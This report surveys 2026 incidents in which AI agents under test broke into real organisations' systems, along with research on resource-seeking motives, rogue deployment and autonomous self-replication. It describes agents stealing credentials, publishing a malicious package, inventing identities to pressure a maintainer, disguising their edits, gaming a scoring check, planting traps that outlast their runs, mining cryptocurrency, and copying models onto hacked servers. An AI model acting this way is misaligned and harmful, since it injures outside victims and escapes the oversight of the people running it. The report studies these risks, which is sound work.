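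In four of the six runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same real company, which happened to share its name with the fictional target. It took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real records. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the company was real, but continued anyway. Another model, an unreleased one from Anthropic, scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it worked out that the application was unrelated to the exercise.

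In the remaining run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library where programmers download code. It expected the fictional company to install the package, but 15 real systems ran it in the hour or so before PyPI's automatic checks removed it. One of them belonged to a security company that installs new packages to scan them for malware. The package sent out that company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into its systems.

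To get onto PyPI during the hacking test, the model had needed an account, which required an email address, which seemed to require a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, so it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one, all of which failed. It finally found an email provider that did not require one.

Anthropic regards these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had a false belief about where they were. That explanation is convincing for the model that stopped, but less so for Opus 4.7, which continued after seeing that its target was real, and for Mythos 5, which noted early in its run that publishing the package would be a real attack if it was on the real internet.

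Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered a different sort of incident five days after Anthropic began its search. The testers had deliberately given the agents internet access, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute ran one hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

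In the worst incident, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. On GitHub, a site where programmers share code, it also left offers of collaboration and instructions for reusing its accounts, which agents in later runs found and used. AISI's monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

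AISI found no real-world harm, but some of the attempts nearly succeeded. It says several of these failed because people were vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent. For example, one member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it only in an isolated environment, but someone less careful might have run it on an ordinary computer.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 in AISI's exercise included an unsanctioned action, while six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's review led to a break-in. The rates differ so much mainly because AISI counted attempts, including failed ones, while Anthropic counted successful intrusions. AISI's exercise was also difficult, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. Neither figure is a good estimate of how often an agent misbehaves in an office.

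Meta confirmed a similar incident in August. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that one of Meta's models gained internet access through a testing partner's mistake, exploited a weakness in an outside service, and changed another company's internal systems. Meta has not named the company or described the changes, so it is difficult to judge the harm, which could have been anything from an altered test record to a day's lost work.

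### Cases that came to light later

Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by 26 September. That number includes any organisation whose security OpenAI's models might have bypassed or whose website they might have affected, so it is not a count of attacks like the one on Hugging Face. Some agents had used exposed credentials, and others had written messages to each other on public wiki pages, which people then had to clean up.

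OpenAI also apologised in September after an agent hacked an Australian health data portal. CNA's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police website* calls it the first known case of an AI agent exploiting a government website. A break-in to a health service could do serious harm by disclosing or corrupting patients' records or making the service unavailable, but the apology does not establish that any of these happened.

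On 9 October Anthropic published another set of incidents, most of which were unrelated to tests of a model's hacking ability. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) describes one of them. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, had been assigned to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July it filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, claiming that it might have information. The tip went into the site's records as spam, and nobody forwarded it to investigators. If somebody had, it would have wasted detectives' time and perhaps caused trouble for an innocent person who fitted the description.

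The other cases in Anthropic's report were mostly small. In two, according to Geo News' *Anthropic discloses fake murder tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026), models obtained public data for free that normally costs money. In another, a model's activity revealed a flaw that let it use a tool hosted by a university. Such gains would matter more if agents made them routinely, because a company running tens of thousands of agents could be taking paid services on a large scale without knowing it.

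India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, reported its own cases on 15 October. AI developers had told the agency that models under test had got into the live systems of Indian organisations. In an advisory quoted in The Indian Express' *Bypassing firewalls, AI agents accessed data of Indian firms*, the agency said the models read business records, including personal data, through credentials and settings that the organisations had left exposed. The agency named neither the organisations nor the developers, so some of these cases may be among the hundred or more that OpenAI had notified, and adding the two sets together could count them twice.

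Reuters' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026) reports that none of the Indian organisations had noticed the intrusion. The two victims that Anthropic managed to contact in July had not noticed anything either, even though the earliest of Anthropic's incidents dated from April. So the public record depends heavily on which developers have searched their own logs, and it probably leaves out many small break-ins, since an agent that reads a file can go unnoticed for months. It is less likely to leave out a large disaster, because people would soon notice if an agent shut down a hospital or emptied a bank, even if they did not know at first that an AI system was responsible.

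Most of the break-ins happened in tests from which developers had removed their usual safeguards. In preliminary experiments after the July attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could cut the models' tendency to break into outside systems more than a hundredfold. This is encouraging for ordinary users, but a company could cancel out a hundredfold reduction by running a hundred times as many agents. The finding also gives little reassurance about the murder tip, which came from a routine job on public web pages.

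### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

Most of what these agents gained was information or access. An earlier report is more relevant to money and compute. *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by Wang, Xu and colleagues, describes a model called ROME. The team, which has links to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, was training ROME to work as an agent when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside intruder. But the alerts continued, and when the team compared the alert times with the training records, it found that the agent had run the commands behind the traffic.

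The agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted some of the team's processors to mining cryptocurrency, performing calculations that a currency's network rewards with coins. Its instructions called for neither. Wang and colleagues say the mining took computing power away from training and raised their costs.

If the account is right, this is the closest any agent in this record has come to turning stolen compute into money. But the account is only a short passage in a long paper about other things, and it relies on the team's own logs. Wang and colleagues don't say how many processors the agent used, how much it mined or, more importantly, who could have spent the coins. Mining software sends coins to whatever address it is given. If the agent had copied its commands from a website, address included, the coins would have gone to a stranger. The agent could have spent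 the money, for example on a server of its own, only if it controlled the address.

### Counting incidents on X

The largest count of AI misbehaviour comes from *Scheming in the Wild* (2026), by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Its researchers collected more than 180,000 transcripts of exchanges with AI systems posted on the social network X between October 2025 and March 2026. They identified 698 incidents in which a system appeared to act against its user's intentions, in many cases deceptively. The monthly number rose almost fivefold over the period. None of the incidents was catastrophic. In one, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails without first showing its owner the plan.

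The study is useful because it covers ordinary customers, whom the developers' reviews of their own tests leave out. It shows that people encounter this behaviour in everyday work and sometimes lose data because of it. But 698 in 180,000, or about one in 260, is not the rate at which AI systems misbehave, because people post exchanges that surprised them and seldom post routine successes. Screenshots also make it hard to tell whether a system was deceptive or made a mistake and then described it badly, and to know what the user had asked for earlier. A few of the posts could be invented.

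The fivefold rise is also difficult to interpret. If three times as many people used agents in March as in October, and each was one and a half times as likely to post about a bad experience because the subject had become fashionable, the count would be 4.5 times as high even if the agents behaved as before. The researchers compared their figures with general discussion of scheming on X, which grew much more slowly, so fashion alone is an unlikely explanation. That comparison can't correct for growth in the number of people using agents or in the amount of work they give the agents.

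The most serious cases may also never appear in posts on X. OpenAI's agents built their message board inside the company, where no customer could see it, and had been using it for two months before the public heard about it. Companies whose agents damage a client's systems have good reasons not to post about it. The 698 incidents and the July break-ins are therefore nearly separate samples, one of minor failures that users noticed and the other of more serious failures that developers found in their own records.

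### Gains, costs and endings

The table compares the best-documented cases. The failures that cost billions of dollars came from software that had enormous reach but could not adapt. The agents that adapted best were working in tests, and their behavior was aimed at little beyond a good score. No case so far combines enormous reach with that ability to adapt, so agents could still do much more damage than they have. But a catastrophe caused by an agent would be well outside the record.

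The agents' incidents were also easy to stop, at least once somebody knew about them. They ended when a run finished, a company cancelled credentials, or a person declined to approve some code. None of the agents is known to have kept running after its developer shut it down. The closest to an exception is OpenAI's experience, in which later agents used credentials and keys obtained by agents that had since stopped running.

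| Failure | What it gained | How long it lasted | Damage | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Nothing; it used the firm's own access | 45 minutes | More than $460 million | Staff stopped the system from sending orders |
| NotPetya, 2017 | Passwords, and entry to connected networks | Spread within hours; repairs took weeks | More than $10 billion | It ran out of machines to reach, and companies rebuilt |
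| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Nothing; customers had installed the software | 78 minutes, then days of repairs | $5.4 billion for large American companies | The company withdrew the file, and technicians repaired machines |
| Soviet missile alarm, 1983 | Nothing | Minutes | None | The duty officer judged it false |
| ROME's mining, reported 2025 | Processors, and a connection to an outside computer | Repeated episodes during training | Lost computing time and higher costs | Firewall alerts led the team to the agent |
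| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | Credentials, private code, and command of 41 machines | About two and a half days | Five customer datasets accessed; machines and credentials replaced | Many runs ended, and Hugging Face cut off access |
| Intrusion into OpenAI's systems, June to July 2026 | Administrator accounts, and control of cloud machines | On and off for more than three weeks | One internal outage, and a rebuild | Staff removed the accounts and stopped the tests |
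| Mythos 5's package, found July 2026 | Credentials, and code running on 15 systems | About an hour online | A security company's systems breached | PyPI's automatic checks removed the package |
| AISI's exercise, July 2026 | Accounts under false identities | Four days | No real-world harm found | A maintainer refused the code, and staff stopped the runs |
| False murder tip, July 2026 | Nothing | One form | None known | The site's records marked it as spam |

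## Whether misbehaviour shows a drive to gain resources

Most of the agents in these incidents took access that nobody had offered them, and the takeover argument depends partly on why. An agent that starts forty machines only to pass a speed test has no use for them once the program has passed, whereas one with a lasting use for computing power would try to keep them and then look for more. Both would behave the same way until the test ended, so we can't tell which kind an agent was from a list of what it took.

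### Why almost any goal might call for resources

In *The Basic AI Drives*, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His examples included a system's drives to protect itself, to acquire resources and to use them efficiently.

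In *The superintelligent will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because these help them achieve their final ones. Someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to win an election both have reason to raise money. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives*, an AI system could turn matter and energy into extra hardware, backups or protection. The thesis doesn't require the system to feel greed or resent its makers.

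In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test the thesis. He asked what an agent with randomly picked desires would tend to choose. He found that it would be biased towards choices that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. But he found no general bias towards acquiring resources, and he did not think such an agent was more likely than not to acquire them.

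A toy example shows why people can disagree about this. Suppose an agent can take a key or leave it, each choice leads to one outcome, and the value the agent places on each outcome is set at random. It will take the key half the time. If taking the key instead gives it a choice of three outcomes, while leaving the key still leads to one, each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it values most, so it will take the key three times in four. If the key gave it a choice of 99 outcomes, the agent would take the key 99 times in 100.

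Money and compute are useful mainly because their owner can decide later what to do with them. The bias Gallow finds towards keeping choices open therefore also favours gaining them, which offsets much of his conclusion about resources. Uuk and colleagues also cite a 2021 proof by Turner and others that, for agents trained by reward, most possible reward functions make it optimal to keep their options open.

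However, developers train a system for particular tasks rather than picking its goals at random, and they can penalise theft. Stealing a key can also leave an agent with fewer options, because it may lose its existing access if it gets caught. These results show that a tendency to gather resources wouldn't be surprising, but they don't show that any particular system has one.

### How much power would a goal call for?

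The philosopher David Thorstad argues that even if power is useful, it doesn't follow that a system will seek catastrophic power. Someone who wants a cup of coffee may find bus fare useful, but an army would not be worth the effort of getting it. The agent in the example needed about forty machines for its program to pass, and a million would not have improved the result.

A common reply is that a system could always use more power to become more certain of success. This works for a system that ignores losses and risks, or that has a goal it can never finish, such as making as many paperclips as possible, but it is much weaker for a system with a limited task. An essay published by Human Progress describes and rejects the argument that a machine must stop anyone from interfering if it is to be absolutely sure of delivering the coffee. Raising the chance of success from 99 to 99.9 per cent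 is worth only 0.9 per cent of a cup of coffee, while the losses from a fight with humanity would be much larger and the fight might fail.

Human Progress argues that developers should give AI systems only limited goals, which apply while the system is running and are always subject to further instructions. A chess program plays to win, but it won't resist if someone unplugs it just before checkmate. According to the essay, people expect AI to resist being switched off because they are used to animals, which evolved to stay alive. The essay makes an exception for AI systems that escape and copy themselves, because natural selection could then favour those that resist.

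This is good advice, but developers can't simply write a goal into a model as they would into a chess program. A rule against resisting shutdown could fail, as Operator's training to ask before buying did.

Other critics point out that wanting resources doesn't necessarily lead to stealing them. Most people want money, and most of them get it by working or trading. An AI system could likewise earn what it needs, or ask for it. METR reports that some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face asked for access to private datasets through the site's normal procedure on 10 July, the day before they broke in. A few requests succeeded, but others got no reply. One agent made its request with a stolen credential, because the account looked well established and the dataset's owner seemed more likely to approve.

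So the agents used ordinary means when these worked, but they had not ruled out the alternative. The law restrains people partly because they have savings, reputations and freedom to lose. An agent that will stop running in two days has none of these. Its developer does, but that restrains the agent only if the developer trains and supervises it to follow the law.

### What the July agents wanted

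The attack on Hugging Face is the best evidence so far on motive, because METR could read the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. METR used AI to label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour, and found that most had several.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scoring program, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
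| Shared infrastructure or credentials more broadly | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The labelling system was limited to one main motive per agent, and it assigned the scoring program to around 60 per cent of agents and solutions or records to roughly 30 per cent. METR did not have time to check these labels closely, but they fit the other evidence that the agents were mostly trying to pass a test.

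The agents could have received full marks without attacking another company. To complete a task, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of secret data that proved it had hacked its target. Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without hacking anything. But they had read the paper describing the test, and they believed that a second check would disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag in the wrong way. They attacked the other company to learn how to fool this check. According to METR, OpenAI had not included it in the test.

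This supports the view that the theft was a means of completing a task. It also shows that a limited goal doesn't guarantee limited behaviour, since a false belief about what the goal required led hundreds of agents to enter another company's computers.

Some of their interest was limited in the way critics would predict. One of the main coordinators hoped that Hugging Face's machines might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack. When the agents it had assigned to look into this found no connection, it seemed to lose interest. An agent that wanted computing power for its own sake would have had good reason to stay interested. However, METR notes that the coordinator's record ends soon afterwards, so it may just have run out of time.

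The behaviour of the 66 agents with a broader interest in infrastructure or credentials is harder to explain by the task alone. Agents often joined the attack without a clear idea of how it would help them, hoping to find something useful. Some reasoned that building up general capabilities would benefit the whole group. This is very close to instrumental convergence, because they were gathering resources before they knew how they would use them. But they were still doing so because they all had to pass the test.

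The agents showed much less sign of a drive to survive. Some volunteered to test whether they could replace the programs they had to attack with easier ones, even though the test could ruin their own task. One agent received permission to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". Another had plenty of time left but agreed to end its run early so that the others could learn about the scoring program. These sacrifices were smaller than they sound, because many of the volunteers thought they had already disqualified themselves. An agent that still expected to pass could put its own task first. The agent that invented one risky experiment deleted its own version minutes before submitting, because it thought the experiment was more likely to spoil its score than to help.

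The agents had moral hesitations, but these rarely stopped them. Although they could tell that attacking Hugging Face was outside their assignment, one continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Another had a key that could delete or restart some of the company's machines but decided not to use it that way. One refused to take part.

METR's investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations, which might explain why they helped each other so readily. So we have a fairly good account of the agents' goals that week, but a poor basis for predicting what their goals would be if they had more power and a different task.

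### Longer tasks, larger thefts

A system that wants resources only for its task may still take more of them as its tasks get longer. Suppose that breaking into a server takes an agent two hours and then lets it work 25 per cent faster. A job that would normally take *T* hours now takes 2 + 0.8*T* hours, which is less than *T* only if *T* is more than ten. An agent that cares only about finishing quickly would therefore break into the server for a week's work but not for a morning's work. For even longer jobs, it would be worth breaking into servers that are harder to reach.

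The July attack fits this pattern. The agent that started the main message board handed its research to a newcomer, because the newcomer had the same task and much more time left. The newcomer later organised hundreds of others. The first agent to run its own commands on Hugging Face's machines also mentioned its large budget as a reason to search more widely. This evidence is only suggestive, because these agents also differed in other ways. A proper test would give many copies of one agent the same task with different amounts of time and compare what they took.

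The handover also shows that a project can outlast the agents working on it. Some agents set traps in their own machines that would send information about the scorer to the message board after the agents submitted their work and stopped running. Each agent had a limited task and ran for a limited time, as Human Progress recommends, but the group's work continued for days.

A task that can't be completed is especially dangerous because success never ends it. The designers of the July test estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets were impossible to hack in the required way. Ordinary jobs can also be endless. If a company tells an agent to keep its website online or to increase sales, more money and computing power will always be useful. In such a job, an agent that wants resources only for its task may behave for years just like one that wants them for a lasting aim.

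Some experimental evidence also suggests that small cheats can lead to larger ones. In a 2024 study that Uuk and colleagues assess, Denison and colleagues trained language models in a series of environments that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. Some models then rewrote the program that calculated their own reward, although nobody had trained them to do that. They did so in less than 1 per cent of attempts, but further training against cheating did not eliminate the behaviour. The study is about tampering with a score, so it only indirectly supports the idea that taking one key leads to taking a data centre.

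But longer tasks also give people more time to notice a theft, and an agent that expects them to notice has less reason to steal. Companies could end long jobs at fixed intervals and cancel every credential the agent had used, which would make much of what it had taken useless to it, whatever its motive.

### Experiments on motive

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of models available up to mid-2025. They looked for eight properties that writers on loss of control consider important: agency, autonomous replication, goal misgeneralisation (learning the wrong goal from good examples, as the coin-collecting agent did), persuasion, reward hacking, self-preservation, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) and strategic deception.

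Three of the researchers scored each study on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether an experiment measures the property it is meant to measure, content validity is whether it covers all of that property, and external validity is whether the result would hold outside the experiment. If a study failed on any of these, they called its evidence "speculative". If most of its scores were "proceed with caution", they called the property weakly plausible or weakly implausible, depending on which way the evidence pointed. They called a property highly plausible or highly implausible only if the study's scores were mostly reasonable.

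Uuk and colleagues rated six of the eight properties weakly plausible, and they describe loss of control as a whole the same way. They rated autonomous replication speculative because the two studies of it disagreed, and they rated situational awareness weakly implausible. No study had high external validity.

"Weakly plausible" describes the quality of the evidence and the direction in which it points, not the probability of the danger. If researchers had run only bad experiments, the rating would have been "speculative", even though the danger would have been the same. Uuk and colleagues don't combine the eight ratings into an estimate of the chance of losing control, because nobody knows whether the properties together would be enough to cause it. They add that a responsible researcher may never be able to test the most dangerous properties realistically. By their own analysis, a stricter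 scorer might call most of the properties speculative, while a more generous one might call agency and strategic deception highly plausible.

The review has a much larger gap on resources. The two studies of self-preservation put models in artificial crises, such as an imminent shutdown, and neither tested whether a model would acquire resources. The experiments therefore barely test the central claim of instrumental convergence. Uuk and colleagues stopped searching for studies in August 2025, so their assessment also excludes the agents' behaviour in 2026.

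Human Progress dismisses a well-known simulation in which Claude blackmailed an executive to avoid being replaced, arguing that the set-up pointed so heavily towards blackmail that the model was simply continuing a story. Summerfield and colleagues make a broader criticism in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), which compares research on scheming AI to 1970s studies that tried to teach apes language. In those studies, a chimpanzee called Nim seemed to be making sentences until his trainers studied the recordings and found that he was largely copying their signs. According to Uuk and colleagues' summary, the paper warns that researchers may attribute human-like strategic reasoning to AI systems without adequate theory or rigorous controls.

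Part of this criticism does not apply to the July attack, because nobody wrote a story in which the agents were supposed to attack Hugging Face. But people can still read too much into what the agents wrote. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose records it was sorting, and worries that this may have made the agents' reasoning look better, or their work look more coordinated, than it was.

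Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made a more ambitious attempt to measure motive in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*. They gave 13 models 29 tests and combined the results into three scores, for misaligned motives, harmful capabilities and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied these to get an overall score, which is zero if any of the three is zero. Finally, they put the models through 400 simulated cases, in which a model failed if it achieved a harmful objective without an AI monitor catching it.

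Across the 13 models, the correlation between overall score and average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. With so few models, a standard calculation gives a plausible range of about 0.54 to 0.95, and even that assumes the models are unrelated, although several belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. When Huang and colleagues compared individual scenarios instead of averages, the correlation fell to 0.57. They also built each scenario around one of the motives they had already tested. The result shows that models that behave badly in short tests tend to do so in longer simulations, but not that either predicts what will happen in a real company.

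Their results suggest that motive and capability can change together. Qwen models scored higher on both misaligned motives and capability when they reasoned before answering. But the motive score combines power-seeking with curiosity, self-preservation, favouring AI over people, and sycophancy (seeking approval at the expense of truth or safety). A model could therefore get a worrying score largely because it flatters its users, even if it has no special drive to gain resources.

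## Whether an agent can pay for itself, copy itself and stay running

An agent's motives matter much less if it stops whenever its developer ends the job. To keep what it has taken, it has to go on running after the people responsible for it want it to stop. That involves several tasks:

1. Get a set of weights. The weights of leading commercial models are on guarded servers, so an agent would have to steal them. It could instead download a weaker model that anyone may use.
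2. Get compute, by renting it, hijacking it or using what its developer already provides.
3. Get money, unless the compute is free.
4. Run working copies. Besides the weights, each copy needs software to run them, instructions, and tools that let it act.
5. Survive attempts to shut the copies down.

*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which METR published in 2024, treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a threat in their own right. A population of such agents would grow roughly as a business does, by spending its income on more computers. Its size would depend on how much each copy could earn, how much each cost to run, and how fast people removed copies.

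### Agents that already have a data centre

An agent inside an AI company can skip some of these tasks because the company already supplies and pays for the compute. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is the most thorough outside study of what such agents could do. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write as they work, and private information about how the company used and monitored those models.

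METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against detection and shutdown. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a rogue deployment of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, and no deployment would have survived a high-priority effort to shut it down.

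On tasks where progress is easy to check, such as rebuilding an existing program or finding security holes, the agents completed projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. Starting a few unauthorised processes is mostly a software task, and an agent can see at once whether it has worked. Surviving an investigation is harder because investigators change their methods, and the agent may not discover a mistake until it is too late to correct it.

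METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to finish. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. An agent that started a rogue deployment in early 2026 would therefore most likely have done so while trying to complete a difficult task, and so might have had little interest in defending the deployment afterwards.

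METR acknowledges weaknesses in the process. Any company could withdraw without public notice before approving the release of its private information, so readers can't know whether others began and dropped out. The companies could also redact or anonymise what they had disclosed, and METR mentioned this in the report only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the final report, which METR calls a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements.

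These compromises would tend to make the report more reassuring than the evidence behind it, so its finding that small rogue deployments were already plausible is easier to believe. Its finding that their robustness was limited deserves more caution. METR itself predicted that the plausible robustness of rogue deployments would increase substantially within months, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026.

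The intrusion into OpenAI's systems that summer, which lasted on and off for more than three weeks, is partial evidence for this prediction. But OpenAI had started the agents itself, so they were not a rogue deployment in the strict sense, and they lost their access once staff made a serious effort to remove it. The incident suggests that agents could go unnoticed for longer than a company would like, but it doesn't show that they could survive a company's efforts to find them.

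### Copying a model to a new machine

Outside its developer's data centre, an agent would have to do everything on the list. Copying has received the most study. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) summarises two much-discussed claims made in China in 2025. Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that a fairly small Qwen model had replicated itself in 70 per cent of attempts. Zhang and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory put models with access to a cluster of machines under operational pressure and found that more than half tried to replicate.

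The main objection to both results is that the researchers supplied the access. Copying a large file to a machine one can already use, and starting a program there, is routine work for a system administrator. Outside a test, an agent would first have to get into the machine. The Shanghai result also doesn't by itself show a wish to survive. Administrators start extra copies of an overloaded service too, so replication under pressure may be a reasonable way to do the job. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence on autonomous replication "speculative".

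RepliBench, developed by Britain's AI Security Institute, is a set of 20 evaluations that test the separate skills an AI system would need to replicate itself. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying compute from a cloud provider. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these evaluations. By summer 2025, two leading models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time.

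This is a steep rise, but it doesn't mean that a model could replicate 60 per cent of the time, because a real attempt would have to complete every stage in sequence without anyone noticing. If there were four stages and each worked 60 per cent of the time, all four would work about 13 per cent of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13). The models did best at the early stages, getting compute and money, and struggled to copy themselves onto the compute and keep their access to it. The tasks were simplified versions of the real ones, and the UK AI Security Institute considered models unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. It had seen no model try to replicate without prompting.

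The way researchers score such tests can also overstate a model's ability. The original RepliBench paper (Black and colleagues, 2025) reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but it counted a task as a success if any of ten attempts worked. A model that succeeds on 7 attempts in 100 would pass that test about half the time. An agent on the internet might get ten attempts at renting a server but perhaps only one at deceiving a suspicious bank.

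### Breaking in first

Air and colleagues, who work with the nonprofit Palisade Research, combined the stages in May 2026. They told agents to break into a vulnerable server, copy a model's weights and supporting software to it, and get the copy running. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6 per cent of attempts, and Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81 per cent. The success rate of OpenAI's models rose from zero with GPT-5 to 33 per cent with GPT-5.4. These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task, which GPT-5.4 did more than half the time. If refusals count as failures, GPT-5.4's rate falls to 15 per cent and Opus 4.6's to 72 per cent.

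Most of the improvement in the Claude models was in copying. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 gained full control of the target machine in every run that they didn't refuse, but then usually failed to transfer the weights or get the new copy working. The targets were easy to hack, so better hacking would not have helped. The models needed to persist through a long and fiddly installation, a skill that AI companies want their products to have.

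However, none of the Claude or GPT agents copied itself. They couldn't reach their own weights, which were on their developers' servers, so they installed one of Alibaba's Qwen models, whose weights are public. When that Qwen model was the attacker, it succeeded in 19 per cent of the attempts it didn't refuse. An escaped agent that spread this way would therefore install a model less capable than itself, at least until public models caught up. That may not take long, since a smaller Qwen model, which needs only one processor of a kind common in data centres, already matched GPT-5.4's success rate of 33 per cent.

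Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make copies. In a single demonstration, they gave the smaller Qwen model one prompt on a machine in Canada. It broke into a machine in the United States and set up a copy there. That copy did the same to a machine in Finland, and the copy in Finland then reached a machine in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the prompt. In a larger set of trials with the bigger Qwen model, the success rate fell from 19 per cent for the first copy to 9 per cent for the second and 6 per cent for the third, although the targets also changed along the way.

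A low success rate would not necessarily stop such a chain. A copy that made one attempt an hour and succeeded one time in sixteen would still produce three new copies every two days. But the chain would need an endless supply of easy targets, and outside the laboratory each failed break-in would give defenders another chance to notice.

The experiment was least realistic in the targets it supplied. Each server had one simple security hole and no other defences, and each stored a password that gave control of the whole machine, which real web applications rarely do. The researchers also told the agents which server to attack, so they did not test whether the agents could find servers that are reachable, vulnerable and equipped with suitable processors. Finding such servers is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, according to Air and colleagues.

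### Small models on cheap machines

The shortage of suitable servers matters less if a model can run on ordinary devices. Anthropic tested this in October 2026 using cheap internet-connected gadgets, which are often badly secured. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* (2026) reports that small models, with under 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), could carry out individual steps of replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, completed it in simplified tests with some of the security removed. Anthropic estimated that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

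It also ran one model across 15 inexpensive Android TV boxes that it had connected for the purpose, according to Playtech's *Un AI scăpat de sub control are și el o problemă* (2026). The model ran slowly, and such an arrangement would also be fragile. If each box had a 1 per cent chance of going offline on a given day, at least one would go offline about one day in seven, and the model would stop unless there was a spare box.

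Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less new than it seems. Criminals have hijacked household gadgets for years. In 2016 the Mirai botnet took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and similar devices, many still using their factory passwords. Mirai was a small program that could run almost anywhere, but it relied on a fixed list of passwords. An AI model could work out how to enter a device it had never seen, though it would have to copy over a file many thousands of times larger.

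*Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) argues that language models are so expensive to store and run that a current one would be easy to detect if it tried to spread covertly. The bigger Qwen model in the Palisade experiment took up about 119 gigabytes. At present, a model small enough to hide on a television would be too weak to do much there, while one capable enough to run a criminal business would occupy expensive machines whose owners watch them. The paper acknowledges that better hardware and algorithms may weaken this constraint by letting smaller models do what only large ones could do before.

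AI companies have relaxed their safety policies on autonomous replication. Air and colleagues note that Anthropic once listed it among the abilities that would require stricter safeguards, then downgraded it in 2024 and dropped it from those thresholds in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a category that no longer holds up releases. A company could defend this by arguing that replication is dangerous only in combination with other abilities. But the companies removed a formal check while measured performance on the skill was rising quickly.

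### Earning a living

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an agent without an owner might pay for the computers it rents. Customers would pay the agent in cryptocurrency, into a wallet it controlled. The agent would spend the money on computing, storage, tools and transaction fees, and keep a reserve for weeks when it earned too little. Once it had a surplus, it could pay for copies of itself, and the operation would then survive the loss of any one copy.

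An agent would need cryptocurrency to pay for its own computing power, because it is not a legal person and would have great difficulty opening a bank account. It would therefore depend on companies that sell computing power and accept cryptocurrency, which gives defenders a fairly small number of places to watch. Playtech points out, however, that people remove some of these obstacles themselves when they give an agent a budget and permissions.

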